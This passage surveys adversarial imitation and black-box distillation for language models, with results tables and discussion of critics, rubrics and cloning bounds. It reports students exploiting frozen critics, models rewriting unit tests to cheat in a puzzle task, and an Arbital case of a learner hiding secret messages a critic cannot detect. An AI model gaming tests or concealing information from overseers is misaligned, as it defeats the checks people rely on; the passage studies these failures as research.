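The hardware tests are demonstrations without success rates. Zhang and colleagues moved the 12-clip comparison to other software that had a well-tuned version of AMP, because their AMP baseline had learned some tasks poorly in the original setup. It is therefore unclear how much tuning would have helped AMP on the harder tasks. Training the second policy makes each iteration take 1.5 to 2 times as long, and the task policy may still reproduce only some of the recorded behaviours.

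### Forgetting earlier mistakes

Once a learner stops swerving, its new data contain no swerves. Further training may then change the discriminator's score for swerving without affecting its loss, and the learner may start swerving again. A replay buffer prevents this by keeping samples from earlier policies in the discriminator's training data. AIRL used such a buffer, and Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest buffers they tried.

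Old samples also change the density ratio that the discriminator estimates, which now compares the expert with a mixture of present and past learners. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in language models. It builds on generative adversarial distillation, in which a discriminator learns to score a teacher model's answer above a student's answer to the same prompt, and the score becomes the student's reward. The "negatives" are the student's answers.

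For each prompt, the best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to its probability among the negatives, plus a constant. If all negatives come from the latest student, every policy update changes the reward the discriminator is supposed to learn. In an example from Ma and colleagues with two possible answers, A and B, the teacher gives A 80% of the time, the current student 20%, and recent students 50%.

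| Negatives | Share of A | Share of B | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current student only | 0.20 | 0.80 | $\ln\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.2/0.8} = 2.77$ |
| Half current, half recent | 0.35 | 0.65 | $\ln\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} = 2.01$ |

The mixture still favours A, but it reacts less when the student temporarily uses A less. The mixture can also be out of date. If the student matched the teacher while the pool still contained equal shares of A and B, fresh negatives would give a gap of zero, but the mixture would still favour A by 0.77 and push the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that old negatives make the reward more accurate if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they add, but they assume this condition holds and do not measure it. Their pool covers only 16 of the 748 training steps, which limits the bias.

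The student is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples eight answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards using the group's average and spread. If a group had only two distinct scores, the rescaling would cancel the change from 2.77 to 2.01. Persistent negatives therefore affect the student only when they alter the order or relative spacing of the scores. At the end of training, the discriminators trained with and without the pool ranked the same answers similarly but not identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.80.

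In the experiments, half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. These replaced fresh comparisons, so both methods used the same number of examples and discriminator updates. The student always trained on its own new answers. The teacher data were 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat, and the students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each student trained for one epoch (a full pass through the data) with ordinary fine-tuning and two epochs with adversarial training.

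Three other language models graded the students on four sets of prompts, one of which came from the same source as the training data. A score of 50 means that the student's answers were as good as the reference answers. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Student | Judge | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Fresh negatives | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
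| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over fresh negatives and scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These combinations share answers and prompts, so they are far from independent, and each method had only three training runs per student. The gains are still large compared with what the adversarial game achieved without the pool. For the Qwen student under the Qwen3.5 judge, fresh negatives beat plain fine-tuning by 0.1 points and persistent negatives by 1.4.

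The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers also varied less. In one run, its standard deviation over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, its lowest value rose from 0.414 to 0.461, and the number of measurements below 0.5 fell from six to one. Average accuracy was about 0.90 with either method, so the discriminator could still tell student from teacher most of the time, and the students improved without coming close to matching the teacher.

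### When the learner exploits a weak critic

A critic that lags behind the learner gives unreliable rewards for new behaviour. The learner then repeats whatever the critic overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to the common practice of updating the critic only once per policy update. Its method updates the critic several times instead, trains it on stored examples from both the expert and the learner, and clips the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) to a fixed range. Clipping limits how much reward the learner can gain from any single error by the critic, but the gains from many small errors can still add up.

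Updating the critic more often does not stop the cycling. In Mescheder and colleagues' one-parameter GAN, four critic updates for each learner update make the parameters circle about twice as fast, and a higher critic learning rate did not help either. A critic that trains for longer on a small set of demonstrations is also more likely to memorise them, which brings back the problem of an overconfident discriminator.

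Small policy steps also reduce the lag, since the learner cannot move far before the critic trains on its new behaviour. Many later systems, including PDM, replace GAIL's TRPO with the simpler proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates, which is 20% in PDM. Ma and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which limits the total change over training.

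### A test of half a million agents

These remedies interact, so testing them one at a time can mislead. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices at once. They trained over 120,000 agents to rule out the clearly poor options, then over 250,000 more, from which they drew most of their conclusions. The ten tasks were five kinds of simulated locomotion and five datasets for a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The researchers scored each agent by its average return during training, which favours fast learning. They compared options by the 95th percentile of these scores, roughly what a designer could expect from the best of 13 random settings.

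| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, did best overall; gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay came close |
| Discriminator's learning rate | Without regularisation inside the network, the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's |
| Scaling of inputs | Often mattered more than the reward function or learning algorithm, but could help or hurt |
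| Discriminator's depth | One hidden layer was best |
| Reward clipping | Helped FAIRL's exponential reward a lot, GAIL's a little and the others not at all |
| Learning algorithm | Methods that reuse old data needed far fewer simulated steps than PPO |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small, are standard tools of supervised learning. Their success suggests that much of what looks like adversarial instability is ordinary overfitting. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, well-tuned agents did about as well without any regulariser, so such tasks, on which earlier work on adversarial imitation mainly relied, are a poor place to compare stabilisers. The rankings also depend on the setting. In Chirra and colleagues' later tests on miniature Atari games, GAIL scored worst with spectral normalisation. PPO needs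 a lot of data, but this matters less now that PDM can run 8,192 simulations in parallel on one graphics card.

The study compared demonstrations from people and from a trained program on the door and hammer tasks, which had both. With human data, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped, although including them was better for most program-generated data. The best regulariser was a loss that allows for the possibility that some of the learner's samples are already as good as the expert's.

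Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People pause to think, so the same state can lead to either waiting or acting. They could also stop when they thought the task was done, whereas the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The learner may therefore be unable to match the demonstrations exactly, in which case a powerful discriminator will always find the difference. Two tasks are not enough to establish general rules for human data, but they show that a method tuned on a program's demonstrations may need different settings for a person's.

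### What convergence proofs assume

Convergence theorems, such as the one Dann and colleagues prove for their simulator-learning game, typically require two conditions. The payoff must be convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, so that neither can get stuck at a merely local optimum. Both players must also have low regret, which is the difference between a player's total result over $T$ rounds and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the regrets are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the players' average strategies come within $(R_1+R_2)/T$ of a saddle point. If each regret is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.02.

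Dann and colleagues conclude that this rules out cycling, but that is true only of the averages. In the $xy$ game, if the players take turns, they circle for ever while their average position approaches zero. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the averages converge at a rate of $1/T$ when players take turns, provided that the steps are small and the solution uses every available option with some probability. Syed and Schapire's early method could rely on such guarantees because it kept every policy and chose one at random for each drive. Deep learning systems usually keep only the last network, and averaging the weights of several networks does not average their policies.

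Neural networks also break the convexity condition. Even if the payoff is a simple function of policies and rewards, training adjusts network weights, and the payoff is generally not convex or concave in those weights. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games of this kind, in which each player's parameters determine its output and the payoff is a simple function of the outputs. Gradient training in these games can cycle, or stop at a point that isn't a solution because small changes to the parameters no longer affect a player's output.

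Training can still work well where no theorem applies. Dann and colleagues tested their own networks on the simulated Hopper, varying the maximum weight that the simulator's training could give to difficult examples found by the adversary. With a maximum of 3, the error in difficult situations was 0.077 and varied little between runs. With a maximum of 10, the error was 0.119 and varied almost three times as much, though it was still lower than the 0.140 from ordinary training.

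Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, gave what they describe as the first proof that training GAIL with neural networks reaches a global optimum. This need not contradict Luo and colleagues, since the optimum of a game with a randomness bonus can differ from the expert's policy. Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier proofs and found that those showing convergence to the expert's policy relied on strong assumptions, such as independent samples, an environment with linear structure or a strongly concave objective. Samples from a moving robot are not independent, because each state depends on the one before.

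## Critics that judge whole answers from language models

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, which makes it a policy in the same sense as the toy car's driver. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Each action adds one token to the end, so the dynamics are known exactly.

A critic that reads text cannot pass its gradient back to the learner because the learner samples discrete words, whereas in GAIL the obstacle was an environment with unknown equations. A small change in the learner's weights might raise the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.51, but the text still contains either "yes" or "no", with no intermediate value from which to compute a gradient. The learner is therefore trained by reinforcement learning, with the critic's score as the reward.

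The five training methods below all use versions of GRPO, which rescales the scores of a group of answers as described in the previous section. In its standard form, scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become weights of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in the update. Every token in an answer gets that answer's weight, so when the weight is negative, the update makes a sound first paragraph less likely along with the mistake that follows it.

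### Ranking the expert's answer above the learner's

An ordinary discriminator classifies each answer separately. One can instead train the critic on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one from the expert, $y_E$, and one from the learner, $y_L$. The critic gives each answer a score $u$, and its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(u(x,y_E)-u(x,y_L)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is the expert's, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the expert's answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

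The critic's loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change it. Such a shift is harmless because GRPO subtracts the group's average. As in the previous section, the best score is the log density ratio, $\ln(p/q)$, plus a constant for each prompt, where $p$ and $q$ are the expert's and learner's probabilities of giving the answer. The average of this score over the learner's own answers is that constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

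Supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for behavioural cloning in language models, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead. That divergence is large when the learner leaves out answers the expert gives, while $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is large when the learner gives answers the expert almost never would. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution over ten outcomes had several peaks and a student whose distribution could have only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the peaks and the gaps between them, while adversarial training concentrated it on a peak the student could reach.

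### Imitating a model known only by its text

Companies often sell access to a model that returns text but not token probabilities. Chi and colleagues designed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) to train a student model on the answers of such a teacher. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs one score after the last token. For one pass through the data, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to rank answers. The two then train against each other for two more passes.

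The table compares GAD with fine-tuning on the same teacher answers. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and scored the students against it. "Other prompts" is the average score on three test sets from outside the training source.

| Student | Chat prompts: original | Fine-tuned | GAD | Other prompts: original | Fine-tuned | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
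| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

The teacher scored 51.7 on the chat prompts and 49.8 on the others, so the largest student slightly outscored the model it was imitating. Length may explain part of this. On the chat prompts, that student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student, and the judge was told to consider the level of detail. The researchers also picked each method's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score. Human raters provide some independent support. They preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

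Fine-tuned students shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD students did but scored lower, so copying the teacher's phrases evidently doesn't make a student's answers as good as the teacher's.

The discriminator has to keep training. When Chi and colleagues trained one on a fixed student's answers and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With joint training, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps. The pairwise loss also mattered. With ordinary cross-entropy instead, the 3B student scored 47.9 on the chat prompts and 46.4 on the others, barely above fine-tuning. Without early training for the discriminator, the 7B student did slightly worse than its fine-tuned version on both sets of prompts.

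### A critic that writes out its reasoning

GAD's critic produces a number without written reasoning, which may be enough to judge the tone of a chat reply but not to check a calculation. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic that reasons in words before it decides. Its method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), uses a set of questions and expert answers to train a learner to reason, without a program to check correctness.

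Such data contain the expert's answers but not the reasoning behind them. Maximum likelihood would require summing the learner's probability of reaching an answer over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains. RARO instead lets the learner generate any reasoning and passes only the final answer to the critic.

The critic receives two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the learner, and must identify the expert's or call a tie. Its reward is 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the learner's, and an intermediate value $\tau_c$ for a tie. The learner's reward is 1 if the critic picks the learner's answer, 0 if it picks the expert's, and $\tau_l$ for a tie. One model plays both roles, and reinforcement learning trains it on both at once.

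The tie option matters most when the learner's answers are almost as good as the expert's. In tests on mathematics problems, tie rewards of $\tau_c = 0.55$ for the critic and $\tau_l = 0.6$ for the learner worked well. A critic with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average by choosing an answer, which is more than it earns for a tie. If the answers are equally good, choosing earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by declaring a tie. The learner then receives 0.6 each time instead of a random reward of 0 or 1, which would add noise to its training.

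Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry. Countdown is a puzzle in which the learner must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem to a human expert's. The "own-probability reward" method rewards reasoning after which the learner itself gives the expert's answer a high probability.

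| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Own-probability reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement possible with a verifier on Countdown, and between 55% and 60% on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer requires only arithmetic, so the critic can in effect become a verifier. Checking a DeepMath answer often requires solving the problem, which a critic of the same ability as the learner will sometimes fail to do.

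On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell to 35.4% without a buffer of old answers and to 35.9% when the critic did not reason, both about the level of fine-tuning. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time and 38.6% without the tie. The standard errors are nearly two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

After training, the critic can also judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the learner's answers to the same problem, choosing the winner of each match. This raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%.

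### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When the expert's reasoning is available, a critic can score that too, but it may learn to recognise the expert's writing style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this in its method, R-AIRL, by changing the labels. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the learner's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. Both groups then contain both styles, so the critic cannot separate them by style alone.

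At each token, the critic outputs the probability $D$ that the solution so far belongs to the positive group. The reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, as in AIRL but without AIRL's policy and shaping terms. The researchers trained critics on the last token only, on every 15th token, and on every token. During policy training, they averaged the rewards over the solution and gave all its tokens the same weight, so even the densest reward gives the learner no information about which step to change.

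The table shows the percentage of school arithmetic (GSM8K), mixed academic (MMLU-Pro) and clinical (MedReason) questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Task and learner | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
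| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

The best version of R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows, but only the gains on GSM8K clearly exceed the statistical uncertainty of about two points on each figure. The labels also contain more information than the phrase "demonstrations only" implies. Researchers usually verify GSM8K solutions by checking whether they reach the expert's final answer, and the learner could be rewarded directly for passing that check. The gains may come as much from reinforcement learning on correct answers as from the adversarial critic.

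The second use of the reward is reranking, in which the learner writes 16 solutions and the critic picks the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The weakest learner gained the most, 17.4 points, as its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, but it remained far below the 85.8% that the last-token version achieved without reranking. Qwen3-4B is a more convincing example, rising from 53.5% to 62.2% on MMLU-Pro. Critics also improved the choice among another model's solutions in all 18 combinations of critic and task tested. With many samples, a simple majority vote matched the critic's pick, and a vote weighted by the critic's rewards did best.

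The third use is to find where a solution goes wrong. The researchers took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the steepest drop in reward from one token to the next. With scores every 15 tokens, the best critic located the error to within seven tokens 86.1% of the time, though chance would give 56% because the target is so wide. A critic that scored every token had a more impressive result on a stricter test, coming within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against 12% by chance. Planted errors are probably easier to find than a model's own, since the critic had trained on solutions with inserted errors. The evidence for natural mistakes consists of selected examples.

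### Counting resemblance only when the answer is correct

Many tasks have a verifier that checks something useful but incomplete. Unit tests can establish that a program works but not that another programmer would want to read it. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies the two signals, as described in the section on classifier rewards:

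$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer passes}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the answer that the discriminator receives. Failing answers get no reward, so the discriminator needs to train only on the learner's passing answers.

Damani and colleagues argue that multiplying correctness by the critic's score $D$ makes correctness the primary aim. This is true for a single answer, because a failing answer always scores below a passing one, but the learner can still raise its expected reward by giving up some correct answers for a closer resemblance to the expert. A policy's expected reward is its pass rate times the average $D$ of its passing answers. A policy that passes 80% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.25 earns 0.20, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average of 0.5 earns 0.25.

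VARL's first task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the unit tests alone taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and its edits were about as small as a human's. Fine-tuning also produced small edits but barely improved accuracy.

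In the second task, writing stories, the verifier was itself a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, as scored by a different judge. A model trained on the verifier's verdict alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. The discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the learner's stories swung up and down during training.

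In the third task, the model had to solve a number puzzle in one file and return a second file of tests unchanged, but the setup deliberately didn't prevent it from rewriting the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Under VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and cheating fell to 1%.

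This happened although a tenth of the demonstrations cheated. If the learner cheats in 90% of its passing answers, the ideal discriminator scores cheating at $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and honest work at 0.9. If the learner cheats in 10% of them, both score 0.5, and below that rate the discriminator would score cheating higher. Matching the demonstrations therefore does not explain the final rate of 1%. Cheating may have stayed rare because the learner sampled it too seldom for reinforcement learning to reinforce it much.

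### Written criteria instead of a trained discriminator

A discriminator's score does not show what an answer lacks. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this score with a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language. For each prompt, the teacher model reads four of its own answers and eight of the student's, then writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight. The teacher then marks each student answer against the rubric without being told which model wrote the answer. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight.

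One problem asks for a number $n$ that makes $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the first three terms equal $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but did not give the general argument. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Under the rubric, they scored 17 and 5 points out of 22, or 0.77 and 0.23. When the teacher gave each a single overall mark, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55.

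Hong and colleagues compared the methods on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-4B as the student and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The first two columns cover the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American contest, and the third covers the November 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Harvard–MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 24.2 | 20.8 | 7.1 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 14.1 |
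| Overall mark from the teacher | 62.5 | 56.6 | 38.8 |
| Rubric | 65.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 |

GAD improved the student only slightly, about as much as fine-tuning did in a separate comparison with a smaller teacher (26.7 on AIME 2024). Most of the rubric method's advantage over GAD comes from having a strong model grade every attempt, rather than from the rubric itself. An overall mark from the teacher worked nearly as well, and criteria written without seeing anyone's answers reached 60.8 on AIME 2024. Grading every attempt requires many more calls to the teacher than GAD, which needs only a fixed set of the teacher's answers. It also passes any bias in the teacher's grading to the student.

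The choice of teacher answers still matters if the rubric uses them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 47.1% when the rubric used one teacher answer instead of four, probably because the criteria then penalised valid solutions that used a different method.

Hong and colleagues also tested how well different signals separate correct from incorrect solutions. The rubric scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's probability of writing each solution did so only 35% of the time, so the teacher tended to assign higher probability to the incorrect solutions in this test. The test does not directly measure a discriminator's ideal score, which also depends on the learner's probabilities, but it shows that resemblance to the teacher's solutions can be a poor guide to correctness.

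### The best imitation may be a failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed this problem in the early years of generative adversarial networks. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can either stack them in ten seconds or knock the pile over exactly as a person does.

GAIL's distance is smaller here for constant failure than for the slow success that the designer wants. The person never stacks slowly in the demonstrations, so a robot that always does has the maximum divergence from the person, 1.39. A robot that always fails has a divergence of 1.19, because the person sometimes fails too. Constant failure is also a closer match than any mixture of the two behaviours.

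To fix this, Christiano proposes that the expert cooperate with the learner. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the learner tries to pass for the human expert, and a critic tries to tell them apart. The expert must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like the learner. The person stacking blocks would slow down to ten seconds, so that the critic could no longer identify the robot by its speed, only by its failures. In another example, from Arbital, a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot reach. The critic learns to treat collecting stars as a sign of a human, so the learner wastes effort on stars when it could have scored well by other means. The expert prevents this by no longer collecting them.

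The learner can then acquire what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities, which is whatever both can do in ways the critic cannot tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if the human can only walk and the learner can only crawl, both can move, but the intersection includes no way of moving because the critic can tell walking from crawling.

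This approach is attractive for safety because the learner is trained only to resemble a person doing the task, not to bring about results in the world. A person would be very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if the learner took one and the critic could recognise it, the critic could tell the learner from a person.

Zhang and colleagues unintentionally tested part of this idea in the previous section's parallel-policy experiment. When they rewarded the tracking policy, which served as the expert, only for resembling the learner, both policies failed. Christiano's condition that the expert must always complete the task is therefore essential. None of the five text methods has an expert that adapts its answers to resemble the learner's.

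### When the critic misses the difference

Christiano assumes that the critic can tell success from failure, but the evidence from language models is mixed. RARO's critic seems to have done so on Countdown, where answers are easy to check. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing task, a learner trained on the discriminator's reward alone made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate. If the discriminator had learned to recognise working code, its reward would have raised the learner's accuracy.

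Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes one case where a critic can distinguish the learner's answers from people's and one where it may fail. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the learner cannot, the critic can detect the difference because it can check a completed grid without being able to solve the puzzle. In the other case, people submit photographs of cat drawings, and the learner submits similar photographs with secret messages hidden in the pixels. The learner needs only one way to hide a message, but the critic has to consider every possible way to rule messages out, so it may fail even if it is as capable as the learner.

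This would not show up in the critic's statistics. Suppose 90% of the expert's proofs are sound and 90% of the learner's contain a subtle error. A critic that could detect the error would give sound proofs $D = 0.9$ and flawed ones $D = 0.1$. If it cannot detect the error, it cannot tell the proofs apart, and its best output is 0.5 for every one. Its loss is then 0.69, the same as if the learner had matched the expert.

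Pure imitation gives the learner no incentive to develop such hidden differences, although it may acquire them by accident. A second reward can create that incentive. In VARL, for example, a learner that fools the verifier keeps the full benefit unless the discriminator detects the deception. In the puzzle task, the cheating was visible in the files that the discriminator received. The discriminator did not receive the learner's reasoning, so it could not penalize anything there.

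Arbital's article on human-imitators also describes a method without a critic, which scores the learner by the log probability it gives to the human's answer. The learner then gains nothing by hiding messages, because its score improves only when it better predicts what people produce. But computing the probability can be impractical, as with RARO's sum over chains of reasoning. Judging from this score alone whether the learner is any good is also hard, whereas an unsolved Sudoku is easy to spot.

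Another objection is that exact imitation may be harder than outperforming the expert. A commenter named Eli quotes an example about the famous Go player Shuusaku, in which building a program that beats him would be easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. The distillation results fit this, since Chi and colleagues' largest student slightly outscored its teacher. In Ma and colleagues' later experiments, the discriminator still distinguished a student's answers from the teacher's about 90% of the time. A critic may therefore keep detecting differences that no longer matter and miss the few that do.

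Christiano notes that critic and learner need to be roughly equal in ability. Chi and colleagues found that a 7B discriminator trained a 3B student slightly worse than a 3B discriminator did, with scores of 47.8 and 48.9 on the chat prompts. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that an agent can struggle to oversee even a less capable one, because the reward it gives has to be a good estimate of an answer's value from the other agent's point of view. Extra information can still help. RARO's critic is given the expert's answer beside the learner's, so it can detect that the two results disagree before it can tell which is right, but this works only on questions that an expert has answered.

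## Adversarial imitation compared with behavioural cloning

Adversarial imitation, in which the learner practises against a critic, takes far more resources than behavioural cloning, which needs only recorded demonstrations. The classical argument for adversarial imitation is that a cloned policy's errors compound over a long task. Work since 2024 has weakened this argument for some tasks and strengthened it for others.

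### Compounding errors

Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, and a behavioural clone chooses the wrong action at an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the clone's lost reward can grow with the square of the task's length, to about $H^2\epsilon$. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner trained against a critic that picks the reward loses at most about $H\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the average gap per step between expert and learner that the critic can still find. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the clone could lose about 100 and the adversarial learner at most about 1, out of a possible return of 100.

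Swamy and colleagues prove that both growth rates are unavoidable with an example in which the expert takes 100 steps along a cliff. A clone that always steps off the cliff at the first step, but would copy the other 99 perfectly, has an average error of 0.01 and spends the whole run at the bottom. A critic that scores the learner's own runs also counts the time at the bottom. To bring the average gap down to 0.01, the learner must step off at the start in no more than one run in 100.

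The two values of $\epsilon$ therefore measure different things. On the cliff, matching to within 0.01 requires a fall rate 100 times lower than cloning to within 0.01 does, so comparing 100 with 1 makes matching look better than it is. The bound for matching also assumes that the critic's class contains the true reward and that training gets close to a saddle point.

Adversarial imitation can require a long search. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. With four actions and ten steps, a learner that has to match whole runs must search among $4^{10}$, or about a million, paths. Behavioural cloning makes ten separate choices among four actions, because the demonstrations include the expert's position in the tree at each step. Starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations can shorten the adversarial learner's search.

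In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the learner acts and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action. The loss is then about $\mu H\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the toy car, $\mu$ is 1 if the expert turns back from the edge at once. On the cliff it is 100, so DAgger has no advantage there. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training.

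### When cloning has no penalty for length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examined the quadratic penalty by counting faulty runs instead of faulty steps. Suppose the expert is deterministic. A run in which the clone always does what the expert would do loses no reward, and any other run loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a run can earn. The expected loss is therefore at most $R$ times the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a run.

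A longer run gives the clone more chances to depart from the expert, but a longer recording also tests it at more steps. Suppose the candidates are a million deterministic policies, including the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert in 5% of runs would agree with all of 400 recordings with probability $0.95^{400}$, or about one in 800 million. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them agrees with every recording is about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run.

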